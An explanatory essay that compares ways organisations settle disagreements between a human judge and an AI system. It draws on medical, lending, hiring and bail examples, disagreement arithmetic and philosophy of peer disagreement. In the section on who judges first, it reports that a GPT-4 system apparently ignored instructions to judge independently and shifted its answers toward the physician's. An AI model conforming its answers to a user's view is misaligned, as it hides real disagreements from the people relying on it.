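# When a Human and a Machine Disagree: Procedures for Deciding Whose Judgment Stands

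## The options, and the kinds of disagreement they have to settle

Organisations increasingly give the same case to a person and an AI system. A doctor and an image classifier read the same scan, or a loan officer and a scoring model assess the same applicant. The two often agree, but when they differ and only one course of action is possible, the case is a human–AI disagreement, and the organisation has to decide whose judgment to act on. Usually the person decides. Other procedures let the machine decide, apply a formula fixed beforehand, or bring in another person or machine.

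*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) begins with a patient whose CT scan the physician judges normal and an AI system marks as abnormal. If the hospital has never discussed how to handle such a disagreement, its software settings and the order of work determine whose reading stands. If the software shows the mark in a side panel and the physician signs the report, the physician's reading stands. If the software books a follow-up for every scan it marks, and cancelling those bookings is nobody's job, the machine's reading stands, although the hospital's managers would probably still say the doctor is in charge. If the AI result arrives after the patient has gone home, the physician's reading stands because it came first.

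### The list of options

In 2022, when regulators in Europe and the United States were asking for human review of significant machine decisions, the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton objected that their rules assumed the machine must be wrong whenever it and a person disagree. The firm accepted that machines make mistakes and that human review is often appropriate. It listed four alternatives, which it credited to a Forbes column on AI ethics by Lance Eliot: the machine's decision prevails, a predetermined compromise applies, another human joins the decision, or another machine does.

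The criticism is a little unfair to the regulators. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which was a proposal when the firm wrote and is now law, requires that human overseers be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" of a high-risk system. Overseers can have this power even if the machine is right most of the time. But as Pozzi and colleagues point out, provisions of this type leave the user to work out when overruling is necessary, which means that one party to the disagreement also decides it.

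Under this default, *human prevails*, the machine may advise or warn, but the person's decision stands. When the person sees the machine's recommendation before making the final decision, the arrangement is called *AI as advisor*, and setting aside the machine's output is called an *override*. Under *machine prevails*, the machine's decision stands instead of the person's, either always or only once someone challenges the person's decision.

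A *predetermined compromise* turns two differing judgments into one outcome without anyone judging the case again. For example, a lender might average two valuations of a house, or a clinic might order a biopsy whenever either the dermatologist or the software suspects cancer.

The last two options add a *tie-breaker*, either a *second human* or a *second machine*. The tie-breaker may see both earlier opinions, one, or neither, and may have more expertise than the first two judges or the same amount. On a yes-or-no question, the tie-breaker has to side with one of the first two judges. If more answers are possible, the tie-breaker may give a third, and the organisation then needs another rule.

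### Errors, cost and accountability

We can compare these procedures by their accuracy, cost and accountability. A single percentage is a poor measure of accuracy because errors come in two types. A *false positive* is an alarm where nothing is wrong, such as a benign mole that a dermatologist takes for cancer. A *false negative* is a missed case. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a judge catches, and *specificity* is the share of non-cases that the judge correctly clears. A dermatologist with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity who examines 1,000 moles, 100 of them cancerous, catches 90 cancers and misses 10. She clears 810 of the 900 benign moles and sends the other 90 for unnecessary biopsies.

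Debevoise & Plimpton use a similar example to show why the doctor should not always prevail. A machine that is as accurate as the doctor but makes different mistakes also examines each patient, who gets a biopsy whenever either of them suspects cancer. If their errors are independent, the pair misses 1 cancer instead of 10, while needless biopsies rise from 90 to 171. Patients are better off even though total errors rise from 100 to 172, because a missed cancer can kill, while shaving off a mole is a minor inconvenience. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since two judges often get the same difficult cases wrong. The rule also looks worse for mammograms, where a false alarm can lead to a more invasive, painful and costly biopsy.

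The delay a procedure adds matters as well as the money it costs. Speed is one of the main reasons to use a machine, and the firm warns against giving up a lot of it for an insignificant gain in accuracy. If an organisation makes a low-stakes decision many thousands of times a day, that warning probably rules out any tie-breaker who has to read the file.

Accountability depends on whether someone can explain the outcome to the person it affects, and answer for it if it was wrong. It can conflict with the official rule about who decides. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research finding that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. So even if a hospital gives its doctors the final say, they may still have a strong personal reason to go along with the machine.

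Debevoise & Plimpton then proposed five arrangements of their own, matching each to the speed, stakes and likely errors of a type of decision.

| Arrangement | What happens | The firm's examples | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | The machine ranks a large pool; a person selects | Job interviews, college admissions | The final choice is complex and applicants expect a person to make it |
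| Human over the loop | The machine acts at once; a person can quickly reverse it | Disabling a credit card after a suspicious purchase | Volume is high, delay is harmful, reversal is easy |
| Machine authority | The machine prevails | Blocking an email with a malicious attachment; stopping a truck whose driver is asleep | A human error would do far more harm than a machine error, or the person may be impaired |
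| Human and machine equality | If either decides on an action, it goes ahead | Biopsy of a mole; extra security checks on employees | Both are accurate, they err differently, and misses cost much more than false alarms |
| Hybrid | Each checks the other; a clear conflict on a high-risk case goes back to a person | Mammograms; legally privileged documents | Both types of error are costly and most cases are uninteresting |

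"Human in the loop" and "human over the loop" are both forms of "human prevails". They differ in what happens while the person is still thinking, which matters if the machine is braking a car. Equality is a predetermined compromise. In the hybrid, the person who looks again may be the same one who made the first judgment, a possibility missing from Eliot's list. None of the five uses a second machine. The firm cites a mammography study in *The Lancet* for the hybrid, but supports the other arrangements only by reasoning from examples and offers no measurements of how they perform.

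### Fact, prediction and value

The dermatologist and the software disagree about a fact, and a biopsy will show which was right. A clinic can therefore record the results and learn whose judgment to prefer in which cases. How much it learns depends on the rule it already follows. If the doctor has the final say, a mole the doctor calls benign is not biopsied, and the software's warning goes unchecked unless the patient later falls ill. If the clinic biopsies every mole that either the doctor or the software flags, it learns which was right in every disagreement.

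Predictions are harder to score. In Debevoise & Plimpton's example, a banker rejects an applicant with a very limited credit history, while an AI tool that also considers cash flow through payment apps would accept the same person. The bank finds out whether the applicant repays only if it lends, so its records can show how many bad loans it made but not how many good customers it turned away. The firm concludes that neither the banker nor the tool is easy to call right or wrong, and that the choice between them depends partly on whether the bank wants more borrowers. This conclusion goes slightly too far, because the applicant either would have repaid or would not, and a bank prepared to lose some money could learn a lot by granting a random sample of the disputed loans.

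Some apparent disagreements are very slight. The firm borrows an example from David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code*, in which an algorithm scores one candidate for a kidney transplant at 9.542 and another at 9.541. A surgeon who prefers the second candidate is hardly contradicting the algorithm, because the two patients are effectively equal. The firm advises choosing between them by some other method.

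Two sides may accept the same facts and still disagree about values or acceptable risk. Pozzi and colleagues constructed a hypothetical example with the help of clinical experts. A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding. A scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in one of the smaller arteries of the lung. Mortality from untreated embolisms can reach 30%, but clots this small may not always need treatment, and anticoagulants (blood thinners) raise the risk of bleeding. Clinical guidelines leave the choice to the physician. An imaginary AI system called PE-TER, which performs about as well as clinicians and has been in routine use for more than five years, recommends a full dose of anticoagulants. Dr Parker, an experienced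 physician, recommends close monitoring without drugs.

PE-TER and Dr Parker agree that there is a clot. Both recommendations are cautious, PE-TER's about the clot and Dr Parker's about the bleeding. The outcome would not settle the disagreement either, because if the patient took the drugs and bled, that would not show that the risk was a bad one to take.

Dr Parker's standard options are to defer to the PE-TER system, overrule it, or ask a colleague. Pozzi and colleagues object to all three, mainly because each treats the disagreement as a question of who has the greater authority. On the definition they adopt, an authority's statement is a reason to disregard any other evidence one has. If PE-TER is the authority, Dr Parker has to set aside what she has seen of the patient, who looks stable and is worried about bleeding after earlier bad experiences with anticoagulants. If Dr Parker is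 the authority, she can discard what PE-TER has drawn from the outcomes of similar patients. Asking a colleague takes time, which matters with a clot, and the colleague might add a third answer by suggesting clot-dissolving drugs. Pozzi and colleagues would rather Dr Parker treated PE-TER's recommendation as one more piece of evidence. She might then settle on a short course of anticoagulants, which neither she nor PE-TER had proposed at first.

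This is persuasive as an account of how Dr Parker should think, but it is weaker as an argument about procedure, because the short course is still her decision. The rule in force is that the human prevails and the AI advises, and the paper describes a good way of behaving under that rule. Its case is also designed so that the doctor has evidence the machine lacks. A screening service that reads thousands of scans cannot deliberate like this over each one. The paper rejects a single standard protocol for every medical disagreement, and the variety of cases supports that position. It does not reject deferring, overruling or second opinions outright.

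The human and the machine may also both be wrong. On a yes-or-no question, one of them has to be right if they disagree, but many decisions have more than two possible answers. Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, describe a 68-year-old whose symptoms could come from the heart or the stomach. The physician suspects the stomach and recommends outpatient follow-up, while the AI system flags a probable cardiac event and advises immediate admission. If the real cause is a clot in the lung, any rule for choosing between the two will choose a wrong diagnosis, though admission would be much safer than outpatient follow-up.

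Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, instead sort conflicts by their cause, using three patients whom a physician and a diagnostic system assess for breast cancer. With one patient, the physician has copied the treatment history wrongly from the file, which is a mistake. With another, the system misreads the images and reports late-stage cancer in someone with no complaints, which is a malfunction. In both cases the remedy is to follow whichever side made no error. With the remaining patient, the physician sees no cancer, the system finds an early stage, and the physician can understand how it reached that result. The paper treats only this last case as a real disagreement. All three look alike when they arise, because in each the screen shows a result the physician did not expect. Checking the file and the images for plain errors takes little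 effort, so it makes sense to do that before applying any rule about who prevails.

### Who judges first

The same rule can work differently depending on the order of events. The machine may advise before the person decides, the two may judge independently, or the machine may review the person's decision afterwards.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared two of these orders in a randomised trial with 70 US physicians, who worked through written cases based on real patients. Graders scored their diagnostic reasoning. Physicians who could consult the AI from the start averaged 85%, and those who answered first and then received its opinion averaged 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. With conventional resources alone, the average was 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the test closest to action, the physicians who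 had the AI first scored about 9 points higher.

The trial also revealed a problem with asking the machine second. The researchers had instructed the system, a customised GPT-4, to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but transcripts suggested that it did not. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) gives the figures from the published version. The AI's answer contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen the physician's list, but in only 3% when it went first. The analysis was exploratory, covered 58 exchanges and used a model several generations old, but the gap is very large. Procedures for settling disagreements only work if the disagreements come to light, and some never will if the machine shifts its answer towards the physician's.

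The obvious remedy is to have each party make a judgment before seeing the other's. Bihorac suggests that hospitals test a diagnostic tool this way, with physician and AI each recording an impression first, and then observe what happens when the two differ. Going first may not make the physician more accurate. In another experiment she reports, 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI grew steadily less reliable, and recording their own judgment first did not improve their overall accuracy.

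A workflow can also mix the orders, as in the mammography procedure that Debevoise & Plimpton describe. When the machine is confident that a mammogram is normal, the radiologist who reviews it knows that. Mammograms that the machine labels uncertain or likely cancerous go to a different radiologist, who does not know which label each one received. If that radiologist calls a mammogram normal and the machine had labelled it likely cancerous, a "safety net" warning appears, and the same or another radiologist reviews the images again. The reviewer can then order a biopsy or overrule the machine.

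## What a disagreement shows about who is right

When a radiologist and a machine read the same scan separately and reach different answers, the disagreement is evidence about which is right. The strength of that evidence depends on how often each errs and whether they tend to err on the same scans. It is easiest to calculate for a yes-or-no question when their errors are independent, meaning that the machine is no more likely to misread a scan the radiologist has misread than any other scan.

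### The disagreement formula

Call the human's accuracy when judging alone *h* and the machine's *m*. Suppose the human is right 80% of the time and the machine 90%, and both judge the same 1,000 cases. Both are right on 720 cases (0.80 × 0.90 × 1,000) and both are wrong on 20. The machine alone is right on 180 and the human alone on 80, so they disagree on 260 cases, or 26%. In general, the disagreement rate *D* is

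*D* = *h*(1 − *m*) + *m*(1 − *h*)

and the chance that the machine is right when the two disagree is

*m*(1 − *h*) / *D*.

The machine is right in 180 of the 260 disagreements, or 69%, and the human is right in the other 31%. A person who is right in four out of five cases overall is right in fewer than one in three of the disputed cases, because those include 180 of the person's 200 mistakes.

The same result is easier to work out mentally with odds. The human's accuracy of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and the machine's 90% is 9 to 1, so when they disagree the odds are 9 to 4 in the machine's favour. Small differences in accuracy matter a lot between very good judges. A judge with 99% accuracy makes half as many errors as one with 98%, and would be right in about two thirds of their disagreements.

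If an organisation accepts every answer on which the two agree, its overall accuracy is *hm* + *D* × *q*, where *q* is the share of disagreements that its procedure resolves correctly. In the example this is 72% plus 26% times *q*. Both percentages are the same for every procedure, so procedures can differ in accuracy only through *q*.

| Procedure | Share resolved correctly (*q*) | Overall accuracy |
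|---|---|---|
| Human prevails | 0.31 | 80% |
| Coin toss | 0.50 | 85% |
| Machine prevails | 0.69 | 90% |
| Independent second human, 80% accurate | 0.80 | 92.8% |
| Independent second machine, 90% accurate | 0.90 | 95.4% |

The usual rule, which gives the human the final say, performs worst, below a coin toss. But the first row assumes that the human never changes their mind, and a doctor who sees the machine's answer may sometimes adopt it. A human with the final say has to end more than half of the disagreements correctly to do better than a coin toss, and more than 69% to do better than the machine.

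If the organisation has only the two answers to go on, it does better to follow the more accurate judge every time than to divide the disagreements in proportion. Following the machine in a random 69% of them and the human in the other 31% gives a *q* of only 57% and an accuracy of 87%. This case for always following the more accurate judge is the *track-record argument*, which Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, treats as the main attraction of deferring to AI outright.

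*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyses the arrangement in the fourth row of the table, in which a human and an AI judge each case independently and a second human decides only when they disagree. The paper compares this with a majority vote among three humans, where the third judges only when the first two disagree. With people who are 80% accurate, the vote would be right 89.6% of the time and use an average of 2.32 human judgments per case. The tree would be right 92.8% of the time and use an average of 1.26.

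The second human stops improving accuracy once the machine is good enough. The tree overrides the machine only when both humans reject its answer. If each human is right 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) and they judge independently, their combined odds of being right are 16 to 1 when they agree. A machine that is more than about 94% accurate is therefore more likely to be right than the two humans who outvote it.

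### What a review is worth

A tie-breaker is worth using when the gain in *q*, multiplied by the loss from an error, exceeds the cost of one review, including any harm from delay. Suppose a wrong decision costs 1,000 in some currency. Replacing the "machine prevails" rule with a review by an independent second human raises *q* from 0.69 to 0.80, which is worth up to about 108 per disagreement. An independent second machine would be worth up to 208, and a machine's review usually costs far less than a person's.

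If the human currently prevails, the same second human appears to be worth 492 per disagreement. But the organisation could gain 385 of that by letting the machine prevail, without paying for any review. Berger and colleagues advise moving from a single human to the tree whenever the saving from fewer errors exceeds the cost of the extra opinions. This advice is sound for an organisation that cannot let the machine decide, perhaps because the law forbids it. For any other organisation, the fair comparison is with the best procedure that needs no review.

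These figures count every error as equally serious. Suppose the 1,000 cases are patients, 100 of them ill, and each judge is as accurate on ill patients as on healthy ones. The 260 disputed patients then divide as follows.

| Who raises the alarm | Ill | Healthy | Chance that the patient is ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 18 | 72 | 20% |
| Human alone | 8 | 162 | 5% |

The machine is still right in 180 of the 260 cases. But when only the machine flags a patient as ill, it is wrong four times out of five, because healthy patients greatly outnumber ill ones. A clinic that wanted only to minimize errors would clear all 260 patients. It would be right in 234 cases, as many as an independent second machine would get right, but it would send 26 ill people home.

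Treating a disputed patient makes sense if the chance of illness times the harm of a miss exceeds the chance of health times the harm of a false alarm. This holds for patients flagged only by the machine once a miss is more than 4 times as harmful as a false alarm, and for patients flagged only by the human once it is more than about 20 times as harmful. The clinic should therefore clear every disputed patient if this ratio of harms is below 4, follow the machine if it is between 4 and 20, and treat every disputed patient if it is above 20. "Human prevails" is never the best rule in this example, although it could be if the human were much better than the machine at spotting the ill.

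The value of a review also changes. If a miss causes a loss of 1,000 and a false alarm a loss of 100, review by a second human is worth at most 24 when only the machine raised the alarm and about 19 when only the first human did. Both values are far below 108 because most mistakes now cause a small loss.

An organisation can also adjust the machine's alarm threshold. Most classifiers output a probability, and someone has to choose how high it must be to count as an alarm. If the threshold in Berger and colleagues' tree is zero, the machine flags everything, and a patient goes home only if both humans say so. If the threshold is at its maximum, the machine flags nothing, and a patient is treated only if both humans raise the alarm. Thresholds between these extremes trade misses against false alarms without retraining the humans.

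### Which disagreements to escalate

The value given for a review so far is an average over all disagreements, but an organisation can do better by choosing which disagreements to review. Suppose the machine's probabilities are accurate, so that answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and that the human is 80% accurate whatever the machine's confidence. If the machine is 80% confident, it and the human are equally likely to be right when they disagree. An independent second human then raises *q* by 30 points, which is worth 300 when an error costs 1,000. If the machine is 60% confident, the first human is probably right, so the review is worth only 73.

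When the machine is 99% confident, a second human's review should not change the decision, because the machine would still have an 86% chance of being right even if the reviewer sided with the first human. Only close disagreements with a lot at stake are therefore worth escalating. This reasoning depends on the machine's confidence being accurate, which the organisation has to check on its own cases.

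A large gap between the human's judgment and the machine's is a poor reason to escalate. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) shows why by studying a slightly different choice, which parts of a single case to send to a person. The cases were papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. An AI scores each paper on ten aspects, such as clarity and originality, and a human reviewer is asked about only a few. A statistical model then combines the answers to predict the paper's average reviewer score.

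Under a linear model, the value of asking the human about an aspect is the variation in human judgments that the AI's scores fail to predict, multiplied by the square of a coefficient that measures how strongly this unpredicted part bears on the final score. If an AI rates the clarity of every paper two points too high, it disagrees with the reviewers every time, but asking a reviewer adds nothing because anyone can subtract two points. Asking a reviewer adds much more when the AI gives almost every paper the same score for originality.

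The researchers tested this on 3,408 papers from 2019 and 2021, using three inexpensive language models. With GPT-5-mini, the AI's scores plus human judgments on three aspects (rigour of the claims, originality and significance) predicted the average reviewer score with a typical error of 0.475 points on a ten-point scale. Human judgments on all ten aspects, without the AI, had a typical error of 0.481 points. When the budget allowed human judgments on only two aspects, choosing the two with the largest predicted disagreement led to an error 0.08 to 0.14 points larger than choosing them with the formula.

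The experiment measures how well one can reconstruct the reviewers' verdict, which may itself be wrong. A language model extracted the human judgments from existing reviews, so the errors are probably smaller than they would be with live reviewers. The selection was also the same for every paper, so it is closer to a fixed checklist than a case-by-case decision. But the argument about predictable bias does not depend on these limitations. When the researchers asked GPT-5-mini for a decision, it recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected. Because the model accepts nearly everything, its disagreement with a rejection is hardly a reason to look at the paper again.

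The formula never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed it and a rare concern explains little of the variation in scores. Tan and colleagues recommend deciding in advance that a human will always evaluate such aspects. They also recommend full human reviews of a random sample, since an AI tends to repeat its errors from case to case. Random checks are also needed for whole cases, because an organisation that reviews only disagreements will never discover the 20 cases in 1,000 on which the human and the machine were both wrong.

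### Shared errors

Twenty is an optimistic number, because real judges are rarely independent. A machine that learned from doctors' diagnoses, for example, may have learned their mistakes. When errors overlap, the formula for *D* gives too high a figure. An organisation can avoid the problem by measuring the disagreement rate directly. Whatever the overlap, the share of cases that only the machine gets right exceeds the share that only the human gets right by exactly *m* − *h*. The machine's chance of being right in a disagreement is therefore

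1/2 + (*m* − *h*) / (2*D*).

If a human is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases and a machine on 90%, and they disagree on 26% of cases, the machine is right in 69% of the disagreements. If they disagree on only 18% of cases, the machine is right in 78% of the disagreements. At 10%, the lowest rate possible with these accuracies, it is right in all of them. When two judges share more errors, they disagree less often, and the more accurate judge is right in a larger share of the disagreements.

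Shared errors also make tie-breakers much less accurate. Berger and colleagues model the overlap by supposing that a second judge copies the first one's answer in some fraction of cases and otherwise judges independently. The copying is only a way to represent shared errors. Suppose the machine copies the first human in a quarter of cases while remaining 90% accurate overall. The cases on which both are wrong rise from 20 to 60 in 1,000, and an agreed answer is right 93% of the time instead of 97%. If the second human also copies the first in a quarter of cases, *q* falls from 80% to 66%, and the whole procedure is right 87.8% of the time. That is less accurate than the machine alone, so the organisation should not use this tie-breaker even if it is free.

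The same researchers measured the overlap in six existing datasets, covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest. People agreed with each other, and with the machine, more often than expected from their accuracies alone. In five of the six datasets, the overlap was greater between two humans than between a human and the machine. The exception was rearrest, where the machine was a simple statistical model using only age and the number of earlier offences. People reading the same short files may well have relied on the same facts. Given these overlaps, the theory predicts that bringing in a second human will work less well than letting the machine prevail, as happened in all six datasets.

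To decide whether a tie-breaker is worth using, an organisation therefore needs to know how often it is right on the cases that the first two judges dispute, not just its overall accuracy. Disputed cases are often harder than average. Two machines may also share errors, particularly if they learned from the same data, so the 95.4% in the table is the figure most likely to be too high.

### Information that only one side has

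The formula also goes wrong when one judge knows something the other does not. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, imagines a man who trusts his weather forecaster completely but has been secretly seeding the clouds. The forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5%. The man should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding. He should not ignore her, but he should not adopt her figure either, however good her record, because that record comes from days when nobody was seeding the clouds.

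A user can sometimes enter the missing fact and run the system again to see how the output changes. If the software has no field for that fact, the user has to estimate how much it would have changed the output. Dr Parker has to make such an estimate when her patient mentions earlier bad experiences with blood thinners.

Lange builds such exceptions into a rule for using AI systems that are more reliable than their users. The user defers by default, but withholds or reconsiders deference in four situations: the question is outside the domain in which the system has been validated, there are signs of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not take into account. The last condition is very easy to meet, because almost any doctor can name a fact about a patient that was not in the data, and that fact may have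 no bearing on the diagnosis.

An organisation can test whether the exception is justified by asking people to record the reason for each override and later checking who was right. If doctors who cite a patient's history are right in 70% of those disagreements, the human should prevail when a doctor cites the history, even though the machine is right in 69% of disagreements overall. If they are right in 31%, the extra information is not helping. *h* and *m* should be the accuracies in cases like the present one, and the overall averages are only a starting point.

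### The dispute over equal weight

Philosophers have studied a simpler version of the problem, in which two people disagree despite having the same evidence and being equally good at judging it. They call such people *epistemic peers*. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes two friends who divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other $45. When they have differed before, each has been right about half the time. Christensen thinks each should now regard the two answers as roughly equally likely. He argues the same for two doctors who weigh the same evidence differently, where one favours an excruciating treatment. He thinks she cannot reasonably accept that her colleague's view is just as well supported and still prescribe that treatment because it is the one she favours.

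The general principle is Elga's *equal weight view*. When you learn that an advisor disagrees with you, your confidence that you are right should equal the chance you would have given yourself beforehand of being right in such a disagreement. "Beforehand" means setting aside your reasoning about the disputed question, though you may consider the circumstances. If your friend reasons poorly in hot weather and the day is hot, you may favour your own answer. Despite its name, the view requires equal weight only for peers. Under this view, a human who is 80% accurate and disagrees with an independent machine that is 90% accurate should be 31% confident of being right, the same figure the disagreement formula gives.

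Elga's main argument concerns two friends who judge a long series of horse races without ever learning the results. Suppose that whenever they disagreed, one of them was entitled to be 70% confident that he was right. After enough races, he could conclude that he was the better judge, even though his only evidence was that his friend often disagreed with him. Elga finds this absurd. The argument also applies to a doctor who counts each disagreement with the software as a mistake by the software, since she will soon have a long list of its supposed errors without evidence for any of them.

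In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly rejects the equal weight view because it makes the original evidence irrelevant once two people have formed opinions. Suppose you correctly give a hypothesis a probability of 0.2, while I misread the evidence and give it 0.8. On the equal weight view, we should both move to 0.5, as if we had reasoned equally well. The view also implies that two bad judgments can produce a reasonable one. If the evidence supports 0.3 but we start from 0.7 and 0.9, it would be reasonable for us both to settle on 0.8.

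Kelly thinks that even a person who has reasoned well should take a peer's disagreement into account. A mathematician who has found a valid proof should become less confident if colleagues reject it, because she knows she can make mistakes, but the proof still counts as evidence. On his *Total Evidence View*, what it is reasonable to believe depends on both the original evidence and the opinions people have formed about it. As more independent peers weigh in, their opinions count for more and can eventually outweigh the original evidence almost entirely. Their agreement counts for less if they have influenced one another, much as shared errors make a tie-breaker less useful.

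Kelly's advice to rely on the original evidence helps only a person who can examine it, and even that person may be the one who misread it. He accepts that someone who knows only the opinions of two equally well-informed people can do no better than split the difference. A hospital manager writing a rule is in almost exactly that position, and so is software that compares two outputs. Kelly's view is therefore a good argument for having someone look at a disputed case again, but not for a standing preference for the human or the machine, since neither can be counted on to have read the evidence correctly.

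Elga's view can accommodate some of Kelly's concern. In another version of the restaurant case, one friend calculates $28 for a modest dinner and the other calculates $280. The friend with $28 is entitled to stay confident, because an answer that looks absurd is usually wrong. Likewise, a pharmacist may reasonably reject a machine's recommendation of ten times the normal dose without giving it equal weight. But this is reasonable only if such recommendations have usually been mistakes, which the pharmacy can check in its records.

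Other objections are more technical. In *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity*, Wilson (2010) shows that under Elga's framework a person's final belief can depend on whether they learn of the disagreement before or after other evidence. This would be awkward in a hospital, where the AI result and a blood test may arrive in either order. In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) acknowledges that a person who compromises in every disagreement must also compromise with those who reject compromising. He therefore exempts disagreements about how to respond to disagreement. This exemption hardly matters to a hospital deciding whose diagnosis to follow, though it may look arbitrary.

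### Whether a machine can be a peer

Philosophers usually define peers as equals in familiarity with the evidence and in virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. Pozzi and colleagues doubt that we can apply these concepts to an AI system without misrepresenting what it is. A doctor and a machine also rarely have the same evidence. Hirmiz (2024), in *The epistemic role of AI decision support systems*, concludes that medical AI is not a superior, an inferior or a peer, and proposes a separate category, the "epistemic nudge". Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that AI may be a new case in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

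Choosing a procedure does not require settling whether a machine has beliefs. Elga's definition of a peer is unusual because it mentions no virtues. Someone is your peer on a question if you think that, supposing the two of you disagree about it, you are equally likely to be mistaken. A machine can meet that condition whether or not it has beliefs. Kelly disagrees with Elga about much else, but he also supports treating people and machines alike. He imagines a weather machine whose signal precedes rain 70% of the time and a human forecaster who is equally reliable, and he sees no reason to treat the forecaster's opinion as a different type of evidence from the signal. He thinks it would be "somewhat desperate" to call the machine a robot peer, but his argument does not depend on that label.

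When two judges are peers (*h* = *m* in the formula), each is right in exactly half of their disagreements, however much their errors overlap. "Human prevails", "machine prevails" and a coin toss are therefore equally accurate, so an organisation can choose among them by cost or accountability without losing accuracy. A tie-breaker is also most valuable when the judges are peers. If all three judges are independent and 80% accurate, adding the third raises accuracy from 80% to 89.6% and is worth up to 300 per disagreement when an error costs 1,000.

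However, a human and a machine with the same average accuracy can differ greatly on particular kinds of cases. Suppose half of a clinic's cases are routine and half unusual. The doctor is 80% accurate on both, while the machine is 95% accurate on routine cases and 65% on unusual ones. Overall they are peers, at 80% each. But if the clinic follows the machine on routine cases and the doctor on unusual ones, it is right 87.5% of the time without paying for any reviews.

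## The human prevails: the default and how well people use it

If a clinic follows the machine on routine cases and the doctor on unusual ones, someone has to recognise which cases are unusual. Under the "human prevails" rule, the doctor does this for each patient. The argument for trusting her to do so is that people have information the machine lacks, that they can notice when a case falls outside what the machine's designers anticipated, and that someone must be able to stop a faulty system.

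The first two premises concern single cases, and they support the default only if people overrule the machine mostly when it is wrong. The third supports a power to switch the system off, which an organisation could give to a supervisor without letting every employee overrule every output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one report, from systemic oversight, in which someone follows the system's results over many cases and can have it retrained or redesigned. The paper also warns that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

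### Broken legs

The standard example of information that only the human has comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl. The encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl* describes a formula that gives a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema. A clinician knows that the man has just broken his leg, which the formula does not take into account, so the clinician should ignore the formula.

Meehl's 1954 book covered about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones, and the statistical predictions did at least as well in every study. In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust conceded that a clinician who spots a rare fact can beat the formula. But they added, as quoted in CogSci Summaries, "When operating freely, clinicians apparently identify too many 'exceptions'".

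A few false exceptions can cancel the benefit of the real ones. Suppose the formula predicts that each of 1,000 people will go to the cinema, and 900 of them do. Ten of the 100 who stay at home have a broken leg. A clinician who overrules the formula only for those ten is right 910 times. If she also overrules it for 50 people who seem tired or distracted, and 45 of them go anyway, she is right only 870 times, fewer than the 900 she would get by always following the formula.

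On a yes-or-no question, overrides improve accuracy only if the machine is wrong in more than half of the cases that people overrule. If the machine is 90% accurate overall, people have to find cases in which it errs more than five times as often as usual. A broken leg meets this standard because its effect is large and nearly certain. Most of what a doctor or manager knows about a person has a much weaker effect, and the machine may already account for part of it through other facts.

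### Overrides in hiring, bail and child protection

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examines whether people find real exceptions, using data from 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred. An exception meant hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a green or yellow one went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions open to them.

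The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. Turnover was a serious problem for these firms because the median job lasted 99 days and began with weeks of paid training. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher went with jobs about 6% shorter. This held among managers at the same location who were choosing from similar applicants.

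The data do not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where green applicants turned the job down. The researchers therefore also looked at applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month. Compared with the red applicants hired ahead of them, greens stayed about 14% longer and yellows about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed only 4% longer, and that estimate is too uncertain to mean much. Exceptions brought no sizeable gain in output per hour, which was available for about a quarter of hires. This is evidence against the possibility that managers were giving up tenure to get more productive workers.

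Bail decisions are harder to study because, as with refused loans, nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, got round this problem by studying a large mid-Atlantic US city where cases reach judges more or less at random. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would detain, and how these defendants behave indicates what similar detained defendants would have done. The study covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. A points-based algorithm recommended detaining about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 54% of its recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release.

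The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so a judge did not count as a bad predictor just for preferring to release more people. Overrides raised misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. Angelova and colleagues kept the 90% figure in the journal version, published in 2025.

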